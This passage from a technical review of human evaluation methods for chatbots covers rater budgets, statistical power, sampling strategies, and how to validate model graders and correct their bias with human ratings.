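| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For each of the five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, usually with more than 10 raters per text. But when the measure was accuracy, one or two raters per text were enough on four of the datasets, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt.

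The results for total variation are based on very few texts. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per text covers eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per text covers a single tweet. So few texts are enough in the simulation because the noise affects model B on every text. A real chatbot may be excellent on most prompts and dangerous on a few, and a study of eight prompts would probably miss those few. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and didn't test their conclusions on newly collected ratings.

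The advantage of more raters per text also depends on how success is measured. In simulations based on the toxic comments, with 2,500 ratings, the better model ranked first on total variation 86% of the time with one rater for each of 2,500 comments and 87% of the time with 250 raters for each of ten comments. Confidence intervals for total variation were usually narrowest with ten or fewer raters per text, even where the test needed 80 or more to reach significance at the smallest budget.

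Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations with numerical ratings. When they measured the average distance between a model's mean score and the raters' mean score for each text, adding raters per text helped more than adding texts. With 1,000 texts, they needed at least 25 raters per text, or 25,000 ratings, to get a significant result. When they instead counted "wins", the texts on which each model was closer to the raters, adding texts helped more. They explain that a small change in a text's score seldom changes which model is closer. For example, if the two models' errors on a text are 0.10 and 0.12, an extra rating that raises the first to 0.11 changes the average distance but not the winner.

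### Tracking raters from one output to the next

Both sets of simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxic-comment data, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for these batches raised the budget needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The tested budgets were far apart, so the true increase may be smaller or larger than fivefold. Still, ignoring raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was, as expected from the severity term.

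On the toxic-comment data, one rater per comment was enough for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which all measure how well a model matches the majority label. On the chatbot-safety data, where all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations, 40 raters per conversation was best for accuracy. The difference may be partly because the toxic-comment dataset has only about five raters per comment. When the researchers kept only five of the 123 raters in the safety data, the results resembled those for the toxic comments.

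They recommend that people who build evaluation datasets seriously consider using more raters per text. The evidence for this is mixed. In the simulations that track raters on the safety data, every sampled rater judges every sampled conversation, so increasing the number of raters per conversation also increases the total number of raters. Some of the benefit may come from averaging over differences in how severely people rate, which a team can also do by giving different outputs to different raters.

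### Why the studies disagree

Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that matching the majority vote requires more texts, while capturing the range of opinion requires more raters. For example, suppose 60% of people would call a reply cold, and a model predicts this perfectly by answering "cold" 60% of the time. With one human rating and one model answer per reply, the two differ 48% of the time by chance. With 100 of each, the human and model shares differ by only about 6 percentage points on average.

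Collecting more replies doesn't fix this, because differences in either direction count as errors and can't cancel out. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the misleading 48% more precise. In an average score, by contrast, one rater's overestimate on one output offsets another's underestimate on a different output.

The simulations also give each model as many answers per text as there are human raters. Part of the benefit of a larger K may therefore come from sampling the model more often, which takes no human labour.

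Most checklist studies estimate how often a chatbot meets a criterion or compare two chatbots' average scores. The variance formula applies directly to both tasks, and the simulations give little reason to rate fewer outputs. Homan and colleagues suggest how to adapt their method to raters who score generated text, but their experiments don't include that case. More raters per output are worth the cost when a study measures differences of opinion, such as the share of patients who would find each reply cold.

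### Studies too small to find a difference

Even a well-divided budget may be too small. Statistical power is a study's chance of detecting a difference of a given size if the difference is real, and researchers often aim for 80% or 90%.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies this to pairwise comparison. If people prefer the better model with probability 0.5 + δ, a study with 90% power at the usual 5% significance level needs about

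number of judgments = (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (4 × δ²) = 2.63 ÷ δ²

A model that people prefer 56% of the time has a δ of 0.06, so the study needs about 731 judgments. Halving δ quadruples the number of judgments needed.

Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' replies. Each pair had at least 200 votes, excluding ties. Six of the pairs (17.6%) had a δ of 0.10 or less, and the typical one of these would need about 506 votes. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, three of 15 pairs were this close, and the typical one of these would need about 1,878 votes. The share of close comparisons was 14.2% in a dataset of AI-generated images and 41% on a site for comparing code.

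The paper's abstract says most comparisons have small margins, but its Chatbot Arena figures don't support this. The median δ there was 0.32, a difference that 26 votes would usually detect. Lee points out that clear-cut comparisons tend to attract more votes, so these pairs may not be typical. The warning about small margins matters most for teams comparing two versions of the same chatbot, which are likely to be close.

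A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence that two models are equal. If people prefer model B 56% of the time, a study with 200 judgments has only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. A confidence interval is more informative. If B wins 52% of the 200 judgments, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 59%, so the models could be equal or B could be clearly better. To claim that the models are equivalent, the team has to decide beforehand which range of win rates it would treat as equivalent, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. For a range of 45% to 55%, this takes about 385 judgments even if the result is exactly 50%.

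Checklist studies need similar numbers of outputs. To detect a difference between pass rates of 60% and 70% with 90% power, a team needs about 473 outputs from each chatbot. Giving both chatbots the same prompts can reduce this number, because some prompts are harder for both, which makes the scores of paired replies correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, the team needs about 30% fewer outputs.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate δ and then the required sample. A pilot that small can rule out a very large difference, but its estimate of δ is too imprecise for planning a study. If a model wins 56% of 50 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 42% to 70%. The main study would need about 70 judgments if the true rate were 70%, but the number grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%, which is also within the interval. It is safer to plan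 for the smallest difference that would change the team's decision.

### Rating only some outputs twice

A team can measure agreement without rating every output twice. In the example with 600 ratings, it could rate 500 outputs once and give a random 100 of them a second rating. Compared with rating 600 outputs once, this raises the standard error of the mean only from 0.017 to 0.019. For a criterion that half the outputs meet, with 90% observed agreement, the interval around kappa would be about ±0.12. As with double-coding for a codebook, 100 outputs are far too few to measure agreement on a rare criterion such as unsafe advice.

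A team can also add a third rater only when the first two disagree, which Dorner and Hardt mention as a way to make several labels more competitive with single labels. If labels are correct 80% of the time, two raters disagree on 32% of outputs, so the team needs an average of 2.32 labels per output to get the accuracy of a three-person majority. By the rough calculation above, single labels are still better for comparing classifiers, because using 2.32 labels per text multiplies the random error by 1.52 and the visible gap by only 1.32. Adding a third rater makes more sense when each output needs a correct verdict, as with leaflets that a hospital will give to patients.

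### Giving each rater part of the checklist

A team with a long checklist can have each rater score an output on only some of the criteria. In the previous section's example, a team with 60 hours could rate 189 outputs on all 30 criteria. The same team could rate 400 outputs if it scored each one on 10 of the 30 criteria, chosen at random.

Raters spend more of their time reading, however, so each criterion has scores for only about 133 outputs instead of 189, and the margin of error on its pass rate grows from 7.1 to 8.5 percentage points. The overall average can still become more precise if outputs differ a good deal in general quality, because the sample contains more outputs.

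The team also loses the full score for each output. It can't apply a rule that fails any output with a serious fault unless every rater checks for those faults, and it can't study how two criteria are related if no output has scores for both. A sensible compromise is to keep the safety criteria on every list and rotate the others.

*The RAT* (2026) compares ways to use extra labels when evaluating AI systems that retrieve documents before answering. Labelling only task success gave almost as good an estimate of how often the systems succeeded as labelling every component did. Labelling only whether retrieval had worked barely improved the estimate. Scores on one criterion can replace scores on another only if the two are closely related.

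### Reading part of each output

When outputs are long, raters can also save work by judging only part of each one. Krishna and colleagues tested this with raters who marked clauses of a summary as supported or unsupported. Scores based on half the clauses had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores based on all of them.

Rating a random half of the clauses in each summary works well for estimating averages. If a summary has 40 clauses and 90% of them are supported, a random 20 give an estimate for that summary with a margin of about 9 percentage points. Averaged over 100 such summaries, the margin from skipping clauses is less than 1 point. But if a summary contains one dangerous false claim, the raters have a 50% chance of seeing it. They may also have to read the neighbouring text to understand a clause, so half the judgments may take more than half the time.

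The organisers of a 2024 competition at TREC, an annual series of tests for search technology, also chose to judge part of each answer. The systems wrote answers in which each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, and raters judged whether the passages supported the sentences. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that checking every citation would have cost too much. The organisers chose to cover more topics and judge fewer citations on each, so raters checked only the first passage that each sentence cited. They made about 10,900 judgments of 45 submissions on 36 topics.

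Judging only the first citation in each sentence follows the same logic as the variance formula, because judging more citations from one topic gives no information about how a system handles other topics. But it biases the scores. If a sentence's first cited passage is irrelevant and its second supports it fully, the sentence counts as unsupported. A system can also improve its score by citing its best passage first, even if the passages after it are useless. The organisers had planned separate measures for citing too much and citing too little, but with only the first citation judged, these are identical whenever every sentence has at least one citation. Judging a randomly chosen citation from each sentence would have taken the same number of judgments and avoided the bias towards the first.

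### Rating the best systems more often

If a team comparing many chatbots only wants to know which is best, rating them all equally often spends much of the budget on plainly worse systems. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose changing the allocation as results come in. The team first rates five outputs from each system, then chooses each subsequent system to rate at random, with a probability proportional to 1 ÷ its current rank. With 15 systems in a stable order, the top-ranked system would receive about 30% of the later ratings and the last system 2%, compared with 6.7% each under equal allocation.

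The researchers tested this on existing human ratings from 37 evaluations at WMT, an annual translation competition. They measured how well the resulting rankings matched the full results, with the most weight on the top places. Averaged over different budgets, the correlation was 0.951 with the rank-based method and 0.924 with equal allocation. The gain is modest, but the rank-based method did as well as one that had access to the full results when choosing each rating. WMT used adaptive allocation for its live human evaluation in 2026.

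The rank-based method makes estimates for the weaker systems less precise, so it doesn't suit a study that has to report a reliable pass rate for each system. It can also give misleading results if the outputs come in order of difficulty. When the researchers put easy texts first, it did worse than equal allocation (0.849 against 0.873), because strong systems went on to harder texts while weak ones were judged mostly on easy ones. Adjusting statistically for difficulty raised the figure to 0.903.

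Zouhar and colleagues also warn that raters may change their standards as they see more and more good outputs. Their simulations can't show this effect because the simulations reuse scores that people gave under ordinary conditions. A live study would need the same checks that are used for coder drift.

Adaptive allocation among prompts is less promising. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread across many kinds of prompt, no way of shifting judgments among those kinds does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. Concentrating on certain prompts helps only if most of the difference appears there, and a team has to use part of its budget to find them. It also has to weight the results back to the original mix of prompts, or it will overstate how much the models differ in ordinary use.

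## Extending human ratings with model graders

A model grader can apply the human raters' checklist to thousands more outputs at little cost. Usually, people and the model first score the same sample of outputs with the same checklist. The team then checks whether the model agrees with people about as closely as people agree with one another. If so, the model scores the remaining outputs, and the team treats its scores as human ratings.

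### Human agreement as the yardstick

When raters disagree, no model can agree perfectly with all of them. If the single-rater ICC is 0.50, two raters' scores correlate at about 0.50. Even a flawless grader, whose scores reflected only real differences between outputs, would then correlate with one rater at √0.50 ≈ 0.71. A team that required 0.80 would reject this grader, so the level of agreement between human raters is a more realistic target.

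As with the empathy ratings, the model and the people must be judged in the same way. The flawless grader's correlation rises to 0.87 when it is compared with the mean of three raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore leaves out each rater in turn and tests whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that rater did. The test allows the model to do slightly worse because it costs less, and the model passes overall if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

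That test needs the same people to rate every output. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to studies in which different people rate different outputs. It repeatedly draws a few human scores for each output, replaces one with the model's score, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 outputs are often enough.

A model grader that agrees well with raters on one task may not do so on another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model grader's scores correlated with the average of three raters' scores at 0.58 for image generation, but at only 0.17 for an outreach task and 0.16 for inventing acronyms.

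### Biases that agreement doesn't reveal

In a hypothetical example, a model grader passes 80% of 2,000 replies on the criterion "gives a safe maximum dose". People rate a random 100 of those replies.

| Invented scores | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model: pass | 69 | 10 |
| Model: fail | 2 | 19 |

The model agrees with people on 88 of the 100 replies. If two people also agree on about 88, the model meets the usual standard. But in ten of the 12 disagreements, the model passed a reply that people failed, so it passed 79 replies overall and people passed 71. Its pass rate of 80% for all 2,000 replies has a margin of error of only 1.8 percentage points, yet people would probably have passed about 72%. Scoring another 10,000 replies would shrink the margin but not this error of about eight points. When many people share the rating, their individual biases partly cancel out,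 but a single model applies the same bias to every reply.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the bias in a pass rate can be as large as the rate of disagreement, which is 12 points here. The bias can also run in opposite directions for two chatbots, so 88% agreement guarantees the right order only if their true pass rates differ by more than 24 points.

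That is the worst case, but serious ranking errors do occur. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions in a general knowledge test, to mark the answers of the ten best models, and the resulting order was very different from the true one. This happens because the grader makes mistakes of its own. On a yes/no question, for example, a model that answers correctly loses a point when the grader has the wrong answer. If a group of models are right wherever the grader is right, and differ only on the questions it gets wrong, the best of them will come last.

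### RAND's comparison with experts

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested five models as graders on four sets of texts that experts had already scored. They measured error as the average distance from the expert score, as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 6 is 0.6 points.

In the simplest method, the grader received the whole rubric in one request and returned one score. Other methods split the rubric into parts. For student essays and replies to harmful requests, a second model divided the rubric into six or nine smaller, weighted criteria. For biology answers and AI agents' attempts to order DNA, the grader checked each required point in a separate request. The table gives the errors for GPT-4.1.

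| Texts | Whole rubric | Split rubric | Nonexpert people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.187 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | not tested |
| DNA-ordering attempts | 0.038 | 0.086 | not tested |

Across the five models, splitting the rubric increased the error in 17 of 20 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. The three exceptions were smaller models grading the biology answers, some of which had to cover up to 22 points. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models do poorly with many criteria at once. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail didn't reliably help either, and on the replies to harmful requests it raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436.

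This seems to conflict with *CheckEval*, in which yes/no questions made model graders agree more with one another. But graders can agree more with one another without agreeing more with experts. The RAND test also put split rubrics at a disadvantage. The experts had given each essay a single overall score, which favours a grader that does the same, and the researchers tuned the weights of the smaller criteria on 85 artificial examples. Dev and colleagues suspect the weights fitted those examples too closely. The study doesn't show that splitting always fails, but it gives a team with a split checklist reason to compare it with the whole rubric before using it.

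The RAND report also credits the whole-rubric method with reducing error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But the graders used for comparison also applied the whole rubric and ran on weaker models, so the reduction comes mainly from choosing a better model and is not evidence for the method.

A nonexpert took about five hours to grade 47 essays, which cost $300 at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in 10 seconds for about $0.19. Even at the rates of a crowdworking site, human grading would have cost about 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These figures exclude the cost of the expert scores that a team needs to check the model.

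The evidence on accuracy is more limited. Three administrative assistants graded the essays and three research assistants graded the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, but only the essay difference was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the biology comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points or more, so it doesn't establish that the model and the assistants were equally accurate. Dev and colleagues recommend using model graders to replace or supplement nonexperts. The study gives no grounds for replacing experts, although models newer than the five tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, may come closer to them.

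### Grading interpretations of interviews

It may be harder for a model to grade whether a text captures what someone meant. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, using 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Five language models each wrote one sentence per excerpt about what the speaker was trying to express, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all 3,560 sentences. People rated 60 of them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters per sentence.

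The raters agreed only moderately. Depending on the quality being rated, the ICC ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 for one rater and from 0.74 to 0.78 for the mean of three raters. The grader's average score for each of the five models was higher than the raters', by a mean of 0.91 points. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.60 with the raters' ranking, but with only five models this could easily be chance (p = 0.28). It ranked GPT-5.1, the raters' favourite, third.

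Han and colleagues conclude that model graders are useful for eliminating weak models, because the grader and the raters placed the same two models at the bottom. This agreement is weak support, since a random ranking of five models would pick the same bottom two one time in ten. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also tended to stop mid-sentence, which is easy to spot.

The study can't show whether the grader was as reliable as one human rater, because the researchers correlated average scores for five models, while the ICCs describe agreement on individual sentences. They also departed from the usual procedure by having the grader use the criteria built into a commercial service (faithfulness, correctness and coherence) instead of the raters' checklist. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the difference in criteria.

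In the largest disagreements, the grader seems to have rewarded closeness to the speaker's words over a sensible reading of them. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave the model's sentence an average of 4.89, but the grader gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly stated astonishment. Another speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model described someone with extensive experience as an educator. The grader gave that description 5, while people gave it an average of 2.22.

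### Combining human and model scores

Instead of discarding the human ratings once the model has passed a test, a team can use them to correct its scores:

estimate = model's mean over all outputs + mean of (human score − model score) on the human-rated sample

In the example with 2,000 replies, this is 80% + (71% − 79%) = 72%. If people rated a random sample, the model's bias appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out on average, whatever its size or cause. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

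The correction has its own random error, because it comes from only 100 replies. If the model's scores have little to do with people's, the differences between them vary more than the human scores do, and the team would do better to ignore the model. A weight, w, solves this:

estimate = human mean on the sample + w × (model's mean over all outputs − model's mean on the sample)

With w = 1 this is the first formula, and with w = 0 it is the human mean alone. The best weight is the correlation between human and model scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human scores and divided by that of the model's. If the model has scored a very large number of outputs, n human ratings are then worth

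n ÷ (1 − correlation²)

ratings without a model. The next table applies this to 100 human ratings. Its middle column assumes that human and model scores vary equally.

| Correlation between human and model scores | Worth of 100 human ratings, w = 1 | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

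The correlation in the invented example is 0.70 and the best weight is about 0.78, which gives an estimate of 71.8%. The margin of error falls from 8.9 points with human ratings alone to 6.5. This gain is useful, but much smaller than you might expect from 88% agreement and 2,000 model scores.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) turns the method into practical steps. The team adjusts the grader's instructions on one set of outputs and estimates the correction on another, because a grader tuned to the human-rated sample will make smaller errors there than elsewhere. They apply the correction even if agreement looks excellent. They consider a grader too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2, the level at which the best possible gain is 25%.

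### Why savings rarely exceed a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no scores, no unbiased method that treats the grader as a black box can do better than the weighted formula. They also prove that the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5 if the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades, provided it agrees with people at least half the time. In that case, using the grader can at most double the effective number of human ratings.

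Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies contain unsafe advice, and the grader gives 50 wrong verdicts. At best, it catches all the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 50 safe ones, so half its warnings are false. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ratings is then 0.47, and each human rating is as informative as 1.9 ratings without the grader. With 100 wrong verdicts, that figure is at best 1.4. The grader agrees with people on 95% of replies in the first case and 90% in the second, so high agreement doesn't guarantee a large reduction in the number of human ratings needed.

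In their experiments with yes/no scores, Dorner and colleagues found a potential gain above two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was often well below two. They also cite earlier studies in which the effective number of ratings rarely rose by more than 50%.

The limit is looser if grading a reply is easier than writing one. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot could in principle raise the value of human ratings fourfold. Checklist items may often meet this condition, since checking whether a reply states a maximum dose is easier than writing sound medical advice. For a criterion such as "contains no unsafe advice", the grader needs much the same knowledge as the chatbot, so a large gain is less likely.

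Disagreement between people imposes a similar limit. If the single-rater ICC is 0.50, the flawless grader described earlier has a squared correlation of 0.50 with one rater's scores, so it too can at most double their value. For the interview interpretations, where the ICC was 0.49 to 0.55, the limit would be about 2.0 to 2.2 times.

### Panels of graders that share errors

A team might hope to remove a model's bias by averaging the scores of several models. As with human raters, this works only to the extent that their errors are independent. If k graders' errors have an average correlation r, the panel is worth

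k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.18, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the texts, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such text in 1,000. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts another panel of ten at 3.51 independent graders, even when their verdict is unanimous. Choosing models from different families or varying the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

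In the main experiment of *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), a panel of 32 models answered questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had also been answered by 100 people, and the researchers measured how closely the panel's split of answers matched the people's. On three tasks, the panel came as close as 2.3, 3.4 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Doubling the panel to 64 similar models would add at most about 0.1 of a person. On a separate test with toxic comments, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.5 people.

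The choice of models matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two models in each with ones whose errors were less similar. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the replacements were less accurate on their own. The gains are small, and some could be luck, since the search covered thousands of panels.

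The average score from a panel of models can replace a single model's score in the combined formula. The human-rated sample then corrects the errors the models share, which adding more models can't do.

### How many human ratings to keep

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the practice of validating a model and then dropping the human ratings. Kim instead starts from the number of human ratings a study would need without a model, T, and calculates how many it needs with one. If the model scores N outputs, the formula amounts to

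human ratings needed = (1 − correlation²) ÷ (1/T − correlation²/N)

A study that would need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if a model scores 2,000 outputs and its scores have a squared correlation of 0.70 with human ratings. Having the model score more outputs can't reduce the number of human ratings below 60. A squared correlation of 0.70 is demanding, since it means a correlation of 0.84. With a correlation of 0.70, the study needs 107 human ratings.

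The team has to estimate the correlation from a pilot. Kim warns that an estimate that is too high will leave the study with too few human ratings, and advises planning with a cautious value. If 50 pilot outputs give a correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82. The study would need about 149 human ratings at the low end of that interval and about 71 at the high end. The method also treats human ratings as the gold standard and doesn't deal with unreliable raters.

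Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start from a fixed budget and include the cost of the model. If D is the average squared difference between human and model scores, the best share of outputs to give to people is

√(model cost ÷ human cost × D ÷ (variance of human scores − D))

In the invented example, D is 0.12 and the variance of the human scores is 0.206. If a human rating costs 1,500 times as much as a model's, as in the RAND study, people should rate about 3% of the replies. If people passed 95% of replies and the model still disagreed with them on 12%, D would exceed the variance, which would fall to 0.0475, and the team should use people alone. This is likely for criteria that outputs seldom fail, where even a fairly accurate model adds little.

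### Which outputs people should rate

Human ratings are more useful where the model predicts them badly, so a random sample is the simplest choice but not the most efficient. In one of Kim's examples, the squared correlation is 0.8 for half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan takes 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. By the same formula, a random sample would need about 101, so the best plan saves only 7%. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, for a wider gap between the two groups.

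Angelopoulos and colleagues go further and choose outputs for human rating according to how uncertain the model is about each one. In a test on chatbot comparisons, this reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the expensive rater in that test was another language model, which a smaller model had learned to imitate. On a dataset with human labels, choosing uncertain outputs was only slightly better than choosing at random, partly because the model's stated uncertainty did not predict its mistakes well. Without data from a similar study, a team also has to start by having people rate every output in an initial batch (200 outputs in these experiments) to learn where the model goes wrong.

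*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample of texts for human rating, organised by the model's scores. More elaborate methods should be used only if they are shown to improve the result once their full cost is counted.

For a rare fault, this can be as simple as sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Suppose a model flags 100 of 2,000 replies as unsafe. People check all 100, plus a random 100 of the other 1,900. They confirm that 60 of the flagged replies are unsafe and find one unsafe reply in the unflagged sample. Each unflagged reply they checked represents 19, so the estimate is (60 + 19) ÷ 2,000, or about 4%. Without the weighting, 61 unsafe replies out of 200 would suggest about 30%. The estimate is still fragile, because it would have been 3% if they had found no unsafe replies in the unflagged sample and 4.9% if they had found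 two.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which outputs people rate, in order to estimate how well a model grader agrees with them. Several other models first score all the outputs. The method then draws 20 candidate samples and picks the one where the grader's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People rate only that sample.

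Across 15 sets of human ratings, the method reduced the average error in estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random samples, and it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same precision. It is less certain to help in any one study, since it beat a random sample in only 53.8% of individual trials. It helped most with very small samples, and at 50 ratings its advantage in individual trials had almost disappeared. The chosen outputs are also not a simple random sample, so a team that also wants to correct the model's average score shouldn't treat them as one in the combined formula.
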